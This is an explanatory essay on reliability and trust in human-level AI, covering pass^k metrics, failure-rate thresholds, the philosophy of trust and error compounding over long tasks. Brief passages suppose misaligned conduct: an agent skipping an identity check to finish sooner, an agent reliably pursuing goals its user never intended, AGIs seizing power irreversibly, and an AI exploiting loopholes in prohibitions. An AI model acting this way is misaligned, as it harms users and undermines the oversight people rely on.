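# Reliability and trust in human-level AI, and the ways proposed to make AI systems reliable

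## What reliability is and how it differs from ability

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does its task across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over long use. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of tasks a system gets right, which testers usually compute from one run of each task. Systems built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text) now match skilled professionals on many tests of accuracy, but that doesn't mean people can safely leave them to work alone. This matters most for agents, which are language models that complete tasks in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database.

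Reliability had a strict meaning in engineering long before language models existed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, takes its definition from an international standard: a reliable item does what is required without failing, for a set period and under stated conditions. The guidance is now being revised. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why this definition fits AI agents badly. An agent may reach the right result while breaking a rule, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore measure behaviour that can be observed now: whether an agent gets the same result twice, copes with altered conditions, signals when it is likely to fail, and keeps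 its failures small.

### What "human-level" means

A human-level system here means one that matches skilled people on average over some range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which people and which tasks. The "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) scale, restated in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), places a "competent" system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th and an "exceptional" one at the 99th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated adult.

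*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition of general intelligence, arguing that there is no agreed set of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities into one score. This objection is fair, but it is much weaker against a claim that compares an AI with a specific group of people on specific tasks. Deciding whether to trust an AI requires only a claim of that kind.

OpenAI's GDPval test, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, according to OpenAI's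 *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). On these tasks, GPT-5.5 more than meets the human level on average. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted.

A manager thinking of handing over the work would still want to know how bad the other 15.1% are. For the older GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to grade the deliverables that had lost. Nearly half the ratings were "acceptable but weaker than the human's", and in about another 23% the new grader preferred the model's work. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If GPT-5.5's losses broke down in the same way, roughly one deliverable in 220 would be catastrophic. This is a rough guess because the mix of failures may have changed between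 models. There is also no human rate for comparison, since the experts graded only the model's losing work.

The manager would also want to know whether the model fails on the same tasks each time. The GDPval team ran each model three times on each task and averaged the results. A model that lost the same tasks on all three runs would get the same score as one that lost the same number of tasks but different ones each time. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at one task can give very different results, and they treat this variation as noise around an estimate of ability. That is the right way to treat it when measuring ability, but a user usually runs a task only once and gets whatever result that run produces.

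### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose a company tests two systems on the same 100 tasks. System A solves the same 90 tasks every time and fails the other ten. System B solves each task with probability 0.9, independently on every run. Both are 90% accurate.

Now the company runs the whole set five times. System A fails 50 times, always on the same ten tasks. Once the company has identified those tasks, it can give them to a person and leave the other 90 to the system. System B also fails about 50 times, but the company can't plan around its failures in this way, because they are spread over about 41 tasks and will occur on different ones next week.

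Two measures capture the difference. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k separate runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. For System B, these are 1 − 0.1^k and 0.9^k, respectively.

| Runs (k) | System A, both measures | System B, pass@k | System B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
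| 5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.35 |

System B is nearly perfect by pass@k, but its pass^k score falls with every repetition. The measure that matters to a user depends on whether anything can tell the good runs from the bad. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for this reason. Researchers who study code generation had settled on pass@k because they have unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its output. A unit test is one kind of verifier, which is any model, program or proof checker that judges whether an answer is correct. With a good verifier, a user can run System B five times and keep an attempt that passes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund for one customer and denies it to another in identical circumstances. The airline cannot discard the bad run, because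 the customer has already received the answer.

Testers estimate both measures by counting. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of these choices contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 0.4. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. In general, if an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Testers then average this estimate over all the tasks.

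Real systems fall between A and B. On *τ-bench*, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved 61% of retail tasks on a single try but only 25% on all eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). The second figure would have stayed at 61% if GPT-4o had behaved like System A, and dropped to about 2% if it had had an independent 61% chance on every try at every task, like System B. So there must have been some tasks that it almost always solved and many that it solved only some of the time.

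The same gap appears in recent models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks of one type. Its pass@3 was 0.542 and its pass^3 was 0.312, which works out to 15 tasks solved every time, 11 solved sometimes and 22 never solved. *Claw-Eval* (2026) interprets a large gap of this kind as a sign that a model can do a task but not consistently.

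Strictly speaking, consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions give the same result, good or bad. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of another type in *DMAIC-Bench*, so it was perfectly consistent on them but not useful. pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy. A system that always solved the same 59 tasks and always failed the other 41 would have the same pass^5 as System B, though it would be very different to work with. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by pass^1 and reliability by pass^n, success on every run. This shorthand works if both numbers are reported, but it covers only repeated runs, not changed conditions or long use.

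A system can also help its user by warning of its failures. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reports bugs with 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time. A team that automatically blocked every change the agent flagged with more than 85% confidence would hold up dozens of good changes.

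Besides good calibration, users need a system to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a property that Princeton's *Methodology* calls discrimination. System B could be perfectly calibrated by attaching 90% confidence to every answer, but its user would have no idea which answers to check. System A could in principle have both calibration and discrimination, with near-certainty on the 90 tasks it gets right and almost no confidence on the ten it gets wrong.

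### Counting nines

Engineers often describe high success rates by the number of nines: 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day gets ten wrong each day at 99%, one a day at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.99%. These equal proportional cuts in failure look like slowing progress on a chart of accuracy, because going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, going to 99.9% adds 0.9, and going to 99.99% adds 0.09.

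Reliability expressed as a number of nines has to be stated per unit. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour. For an agent, the unit might be a whole task or a single step within it. The per-step error rate is the probability that a single step goes wrong. Reliability of 99.99% per step is much weaker than 99.99% per task, because errors compound over the steps.

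With enough nines, the contrast between Systems A and B stops mattering much. If B succeeded 99.9% of the time, its pass^5 would be 0.995, and few users would mind that its rare failures were random. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the Princeton work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unsupervised high-stakes work requires three to five nines, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect each further nine to take about as much work as the last. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, drew the same lesson from self-driving cars and spoke of a "march of nines" in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. These are judgements from experience, and nobody has measured how much work a nine takes for agents in general. Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, reliability could still improve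 quickly if the amount of work being done grows quickly.

### Security and good aims

Reliability concerns ordinary use and ordinary accidents, while security concerns people who are trying to make the system fail. NIST lists "secure and resilient" as a separate characteristic from "valid and reliable", and Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. The separation makes sense because an attacker picks the inputs. A system that fails on one ordinary request in a million may fail every time if an attacker finds that request and keeps sending it. Predictable failure helps the owner of System A, but it also helps an attacker, who needs to discover only one of the ten tasks.

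Reliability also does not imply good aims. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended, in which case more reliability makes matters worse. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They add that propensities affect reliability, so the line between the two is not always clear. If a customer-service agent skips an identity check to finish sooner, that might be a lapse or a bad habit, and it may not be possible to tell which from the log of one call. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics, but a reliable system can still fail to deserve trust on other grounds.

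### The proposed routes to reliability

Engineers have proposed several ways to make a system more reliable than the model inside it. Decomposition splits a task into smaller subtasks and gives each one to a separate model call, in the hope that every step is easy enough to get right. Voting runs several copies of a model and takes the most common answer. Five copies would lift System B to about 99% but leave System A at 90%, because A's copies make correlated errors, all failing on the same ten tasks. Checking and revising adds a verifier that sends rejected answers back to the model for another attempt. Small specialised models have far fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the leading general models, and their developers give up breadth in the hope of making them dependable at one kind of task. Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the case to a person, instead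 of guessing. It would suit System A well if A could identify its ten bad tasks.

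## The argument that an unreliable system cannot be trusted with its task

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion question from the Singapore Conference on AI, concludes that users cannot trust the models' output or rely on the models alone to make decisions. This is too quick. A model that made one mistake in a million answers would also state falsehoods sometimes, and few people would think twice about relying on it. A more careful version of the argument goes like this:

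1. Every task has a tolerable failure rate, which depends on how much a failure costs and how much a success is worth.
2. Trusting a system with a task means acting on its outputs without checking or redoing the work.
3. If a system fails more often than the task tolerates, and nobody can foresee which runs will fail, its user has no good grounds for acting on its outputs unchecked.
4. This system fails more often than this task tolerates, and nobody can foresee which runs will fail.

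Therefore, the user has no good grounds for trusting this system with this task.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether a system fails too often has to be measured, and the answer will differ between systems and tasks. Tolerable failure rates also differ enormously. Someone using a brainstorming tool may be happy with one good idea in ten, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a user doesn't want the same output every time. For SIL 4, the most demanding grade of industrial safety equipment, they give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000.

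The condition about foreseeing failures is essential, because a company that knows which ten tasks System A does badly has very good reason to give it the other 90, even though A fails as often overall as System B. The relevant failure rate is the rate on the cases a user hands over, given everything the user knows about them.

The argument also concerns what the user has reason to believe about the system, which may differ from how it will behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies this to coding tools: a programmer who trusts an assistant the right amount only by luck doesn't have justified trust. Good evidence can take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails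 less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 test runs without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. The test cases also have to resemble the real ones.

### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers would say that acting on a machine's output without checking it isn't trust. Their discussion goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from mere reliance by defining it as reliance on someone's good will. If somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there and may rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. Baier also wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might be disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

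Later philosophers mostly kept the distinction but doubted that good will was the right way to draw it. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply because the doctor is professional. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim, and proposed that trusting people involves treating them as responsible for what they do. Katherine Hawley held that trusting people means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it.

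On any of these views, it is hard to see how anyone could trust software. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that nobody can, because AI has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. Ryan adds that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley) reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) extends the point to honesty, which it ties to trust rather than mere reliance, and concludes that an AI system can be honest only if it makes sense to treat it as a person.

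If Ryan is right, nobody can trust any AI system, however accurate. But a hospital deciding whether to let a system read scans on its own would still want to know its error rates. The argument that an unreliable system cannot be trusted with its task would be just as strong if "trust" were replaced with "rely on without checking". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) quotes a definition of mere reliance as acting "in light of the probability that technology will perform successfully", and the argument is about that probability.

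Other philosophers count reliance without checking as a kind of trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people trust something when they rely on it and put its reliability out of mind, as climbers do with a good rope. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but tests it before each step, and so doesn't trust it. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system, so less monitoring means more trust, other things being equal. Ferrario also quotes later work in which Baier herself described trust as "economizing on monitoring". Even people who disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine largely agree that trust involves checking less.

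The agreement isn't complete, since Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, mentions cases in which a person seems to trust someone while still monitoring them. Viehoff also gives a practical reason for using the word "trust" broadly, which is that if it makes no sense to trust AI, it makes no sense to distrust it either, and people would lose a useful way of warning each other about bad systems.

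### When unchecked use pays

Suppose a correct output brings a benefit B and a wrong one causes a loss L, both compared with not using the system. If the system is right with probability p, an unchecked output is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(B + L), so the failure rate must be below B/(B + L).

Medicine has had a rule of this form since 1975. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer defined a "therapeutic threshold", the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available would be indifferent between treating and not treating. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, treatment is better when pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ is greater than pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄, where p is the probability that the patient has the disease. U₁ and U₂ are the values of treating a patient with and without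 the disease, and U₃ and U₄ are the corresponding values of not treating. Setting B = U₁ − U₃ and L = U₄ − U₂ gives the same threshold, L/(B + L). The threshold is lower for a severely ill patient, because withholding treatment does more harm.

If B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 99%. A system that is right 95% of the time gains an average of 0.95 per use from its successes and loses 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 from its failures, for a net loss of 4. With L = 9 the threshold would be 90%, and with L = 999 it would be 99.9%, so each tenfold increase in the loss adds roughly one nine to the threshold. The three to five nines that the Princeton researchers want for unsupervised high-stakes work correspond to tasks where the loss from a failure is about 1,000 to 100,000 times the benefit of a success.

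Now suppose that someone reviews every output at a cost of 0.3 and catches 99% of the errors. For simplicity, assume that a caught error costs nothing beyond the review and that the reviewer never rejects good work. Successes still earn 0.95, and uncaught errors cost 0.05 × 0.01 × 99, or about 0.05. After subtracting the 0.3 for review, the same system now gains about 0.6 per use.

| Share of outputs that are right | Value per use, unchecked | Value per use, reviewed | Best choice |
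|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −39 | −0.10 | Don't use it |
| 90% | −9 | 0.50 | Review |
| 95% | −4 | 0.60 | Review |
| 99% | 0 | 0.68 | Review |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.70 | Use unchecked |

With these costs, the system is worth using only above about 65%, and dropping the review makes sense only above about 99.7%. Between 99% and 99.7%, using it without review is worthwhile, but using it with review is better. Pauker and his colleagues reached a similar three-way split for doctors in 1980, as *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains. In their split, a doctor does nothing when disease is very unlikely, treats without testing when it is likely enough, and investigates further in between.

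### Assisting a person and replacing one

A system that people can't trust on its own may still be useful if its output is easy to review. Such review can turn a loss of 4 into a gain of 0.6. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a forum post, notes that search engines are extremely unreliable and people have made them useful anyway. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about coding assistants, which spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers can read the suggestions before accepting them. They distinguish augmentation, in which a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable on its own. In the table, such an agent gains 0.50 per use with a reviewer and loses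 9 without one.

This objection is correct, and it limits the argument to unsupervised use. A person who reviews every output relies on the system without trusting it, and the argument gives them no reason to stop using it.

How much this helps depends on the cost and quality of the review. With the 95% system above, the arrangement loses money if the reviewer catches fewer than about 87% of the errors. If the review costs 0.9 instead of 0.3, the gain almost disappears. Code with good automatic tests is quick to check, whereas checking a diagnosis may take a doctor as long as making one. Ferrario imagines a lung specialist called Bob who uses a diagnostic AI as accurately as his colleagues do, but uses up much of the time it was supposed to save. He compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special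 interface.

The review also has to come before the output takes effect. An editor can fix a draft, but a supervisor who discovers a wrong refund the next day can only try to get the money back. The 99% catch rate is also an assumption made for the example, and how well people catch errors in practice would have to be measured. Much of the appeal of a human-level system is not having to employ a person to watch it, so the argument applies where the savings would be largest.

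### People are unreliable too

The decision rule applies to people and AI alike, so it doesn't hold AI to a higher standard than the doctors and accountants people trust despite their mistakes. On the task with B = 1 and L = 99, a person who is right 98% of the time and works without review loses an average of 1 per task, compared with the AI's loss of 4. A person who is right 99.5% of the time gains about 0.5. An AI system whose failures are as rare, mild and predictable as this person's deserves the same freedom to work without review. This is a large concession, because for many jobs the tolerable failure rate is whatever good professionals achieve.

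However, matching people on average doesn't establish all this. GDPval, for example, includes no human rate of catastrophic failures to compare with GPT-5's. People can also be more reliable than the objection implies. Another commenter on the forum post estimates that human drivers crash about once in 100,000 miles, with several bends or other hazards in each mile, or around six nines of reliability per hazard. The commenter also says that self-driving cars have reached about the same level, so AI can evidently be this reliable on some tasks with enough work.

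People's limits are also more familiar. Baier remarks that normal people can pick up cues about what they have and haven't been trusted with. Her example of someone who can't is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. Parents rarely have to rule this out explicitly, because they have a lifetime's experience of other people. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* takes this reasoning further, arguing that humans live at each other's mercy and are surviving, which is evidence only about humans. This reply is good against a new system but gets weaker as the system builds up its own record.

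Even if a person and an AI had identical error rates, the AI's mistakes could be repeated in more places. A bookkeeper's blind spot affects one firm's accounts, while every firm that uses the same model may share its blind spots.

### Enough ability would make reliability redundant

A system that always gets the right answer is consistent and can safely be certain of everything, so developers might achieve reliability just by making models more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this reasoning for perfect systems but think it has no practical use. They say that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as models improve.

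The point about harder tests is weak because a tougher benchmark doesn't make refund requests more difficult, and accuracy on a fixed task can keep rising until it passes the threshold. Accuracy doesn't have to be perfect either, because higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. At 99% accuracy, the chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts (pass^5) is at least 0.95, however the failures are spread.

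But these figures apply only to the tasks in the test, under the same conditions. A model can do very well on them and much worse when someone rewords the request, which is the stronger point in the Princeton reply. The Princeton group also measured only small gains in reliability over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy. Greater ability may well be enough for a routine task that rarely changes, but it is a poor substitute for testing under changed conditions when the task does change.

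### A reliable system may still have bad aims

A reliable system may still have bad aims, but this doesn't undermine the argument, which is only that we lack grounds to trust an unreliable one. SCAI describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness. Rabanser and colleagues worry that people will forget it isn't sufficient. They warn that developers might raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that a company might use good scores to justify releasing a system too early.

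Trusting an unreliable person can make sense when the trust may change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this "therapeutic" trust with the example of parents who lend their teenager the family car, believing that the teenager may well abuse their trust but hoping to encourage more responsible behaviour. A hospital that stops checking a model's diagnoses has no comparable reason to hope that the diagnoses will improve.

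Baier's distinction is useful here because bad aims show that trust can require more than reliance without checking. The encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who treats his women employees reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. His conduct is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. His good conduct may also end when his motive does. A good track record supports predictions only while whatever produced it stays in place. A track record may be enough for an agent that issues small refunds with the same powers it had during testing, but someone who gives a system far greater powers needs to know why it behaved well before.

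### High-reliability engineering and general systems

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued on Twitter that AI developers should copy the methods that engineers in other fields use to build things that must not fail, starting with a specification that lists, over hundreds of pages, the required behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for different applications. Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, thinks writing one would be a waste of time. He now works on AI safety, but spent several years as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flies through the sun's corona.

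Byrnes says those colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do in every situation that mattered, and what temperatures, vibrations and attacks it would have to survive. They understood the device well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, allowing for parts that failed. They designed tests to produce large amounts of data instead of a simple pass or fail, because a mismatch with their predictions could expose a problem nobody had thought of.

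Suppose someone wants an AGI as capable as the best humans to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody can write down what this AGI should do on a given day, and Byrnes argues that this is why it would be so valuable. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no specification could have covered cloud computing as a business, because nobody had invented it. The AGI would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to judge each one. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument about trust, because nobody can work out a tolerable failure rate for a task without knowing what would count as failing at it.

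Even so, Byrnes thinks that AI developers will need the methods of high-reliability engineering. The solar instrument had to work the first time it entered the corona, and AGIs will likewise have to make acceptable decisions the first time they spread around the world with a chance to seize power irreversibly. Byrnes regards these methods as the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a very new situation, but does not know how to apply them to AGI. The specification would presumably have to describe the AGI's motivation or disposition, not its individual actions.

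Byrnes considers two ways around the problem. The first is to specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that if the AGI follows the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes, however long the list. If it follows their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to guarantee either. The second is to improve AI gradually and fix problems as they appear. Byrnes compares this to testing gradually larger nuclear bombs to find out whether one might ignite the atmosphere. Small tests don't protect against a failure that appears only at full scale and is irreversible.

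Some readers of the essay were not convinced. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate on one kind of problem in a single model call. Byrnes accepts that this may be possible but compares it to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. (Byrnes calls dependable performance under familiar conditions reliability and the ability to handle different conditions robustness, whereas the Princeton researchers count both as parts of reliability.) Another reader proposed redundancy. If 99.9% of AGI copies behave well, developers can combine them into a dependable system, much as societies build reliable institutions from unreliable people. This works only if the copies don't all go wrong together. A third, who had worked on large computer infrastructure, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each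 further improvement becomes far more expensive and requires giving up features and the ability to change things quickly.

Byrnes's case against writing a detailed specification is strong for an AI that runs a company but much weaker for one that issues refunds, since an airline already has a refund policy. A lot of paid work falls between the two. Nobody wrote a specification for the human Jeff Bezos, either. People who back a founder have to leave many decisions to the founder's discretion, which Baier thinks is normal when one person trusts another with something valuable. They rely on what they know of the founder's character, and they can go to court if things turn out badly. Byrnes's suggestion that a specification should describe motivation is similar to relying on character, although nobody yet knows an AGI's motives the way people know each other's.

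### Unprecedented reliance

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* sets an even higher standard, arguing that people should demand more reliability from AI than any past technology has achieved, because they will rely on it more than they have relied on anything before. Useful technologies are hard to give up, according to the post, and they can fail after everyone has come to need them, as potatoes did in Ireland and dams did in the Netherlands. AI systems are also starting to depend on each other. For example, a chatbot might consult a search engine, which finds a page whose author used a second chatbot to summarise a report on a model written with a coding assistant. A method that works in most situations is not good enough, the post argues, because AI will eventually encounter every situation.

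This is partly right. A system that succeeds 99.99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent uses, and is almost certain to fail in 100,000. But the number of uses doesn't by itself change the tolerable failure rate. If each failure causes separate damage, a spelling checker with a billion users doesn't need to be more reliable than one with a single user. Dependence on a system raises the required reliability when failures harm many people at once or can't be undone, because L is then much larger.

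The Irish famine was so terrible partly because people had little else to eat when the potato crop failed. This suggests keeping alternatives available as well as making the crop more reliable. One commenter on the post gives an example from nuclear power, where engineers assume that every cooling system may eventually fail. They shape the concrete under the reactor so that molten fuel will spread into separate channels, in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. A society with such a fallback can tolerate less reliable AI, because each failure does less harm. Nobody has yet described a convincing fallback for the case that worries Byrnes, in which AGIs have already taken power, so the demand for extreme reliability seems justified in that case.

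## What mathematical models say about errors over long tasks

An agent that can't undo its mistakes must get every step right to complete a task. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate per step, the probability of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the agent fails almost two-thirds of such tasks.

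By the same formula, an agent needs an error rate e of about −ln(s)/n per step to succeed with probability s over n steps. An even chance of success over a million steps requires an error rate of roughly seven in ten million. A 99% chance over 100 steps requires a rate of one in 10,000.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. An agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s.

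| Steps that go right | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Each extra nine in per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the achievable task ten times longer. That improvement adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps, so Sinha and colleagues warn that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially. Pessimists and optimists about long tasks use the same equation but disagree about how the error rate per step will change.

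### LeCun's argument

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each token based on the ones before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture he gave while at Meta, argued that errors compound across tokens. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that these models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated this in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

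At an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Models do far better, but possibly only because their error rate is far below 1%. At one error in ten million tokens, a model would have an even chance of writing about seven million tokens without a mistake. Exponential decay is a practical obstacle only if something keeps the error rate from getting very small, and LeCun's slides don't identify anything that would.

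Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but points out that it assumes errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and cannot be recovered from. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

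Being able to recover from errors can make an agent much more reliable over long tasks. Miranda proposes a model in which an agent is either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track. If the agent goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 20% per step, its chance of being on track settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, and doesn't fall further as the task gets longer. Without recovery, that chance would be 37% after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000.

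An agent can rewrite a faulty line of code, but some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, are permanent. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and one mistake in 20 is permanent, it makes a permanent mistake on 0.05% of steps. Its chance of avoiding one is about 95% over 100 steps and 61% over 1,000. Errors still compound, but 20 times more slowly than if every mistake were permanent. How far LeCun's argument applies therefore depends on the work as well as the model, since some jobs offer many more chances to notice and repair a mistake. Engineers can also lower the error rate by having the system use voting at each step, an approach tried in experiments on splitting tasks.

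Agents have become better at recovering from errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classified 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent using the later model o1. The GPT-4 agent failed 12 times because it repeated an action that didn't work, compared with two times for the o1 agent. The change is large, though the samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

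In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption of a constant error rate per token. They argue that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while grammar and context make the rest easy. For an answer of n tokens, k of them key, they give the probability of success as (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens, and e_non is close to zero. They suggest that k grows more slowly than n and may stop growing, in which case longer answers would be hardly any riskier.

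The distinction between easy and hard tokens is sensible, but the evidence that the number of hard tokens, k, grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If that share stayed at 9% in longer texts, k would grow in proportion to the total number of tokens, n, and the chance of success would still fall exponentially, though about 11 times more slowly than if every token were as risky as the hard ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one test. Long agent tasks tend to require new decisions throughout, so k is unlikely to stop growing in them.

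### When a simple task gets longer

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the per-step error rate is constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

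Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make at least one mistake within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the conversation history and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that point, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. The researchers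 suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple equation for self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely. If the error rate with a clean history is q, and each unit of earlier error adds a fraction c to the current rate, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q at 0.1% and c at 0.02, the rate would reach 0.7% by step 100. The equation is only a rough guide, and the paper does not fit it to data. The constant-rate formula can be too optimistic because self-conditioning speeds up the compounding of errors, or too pessimistic because recovery slows it.

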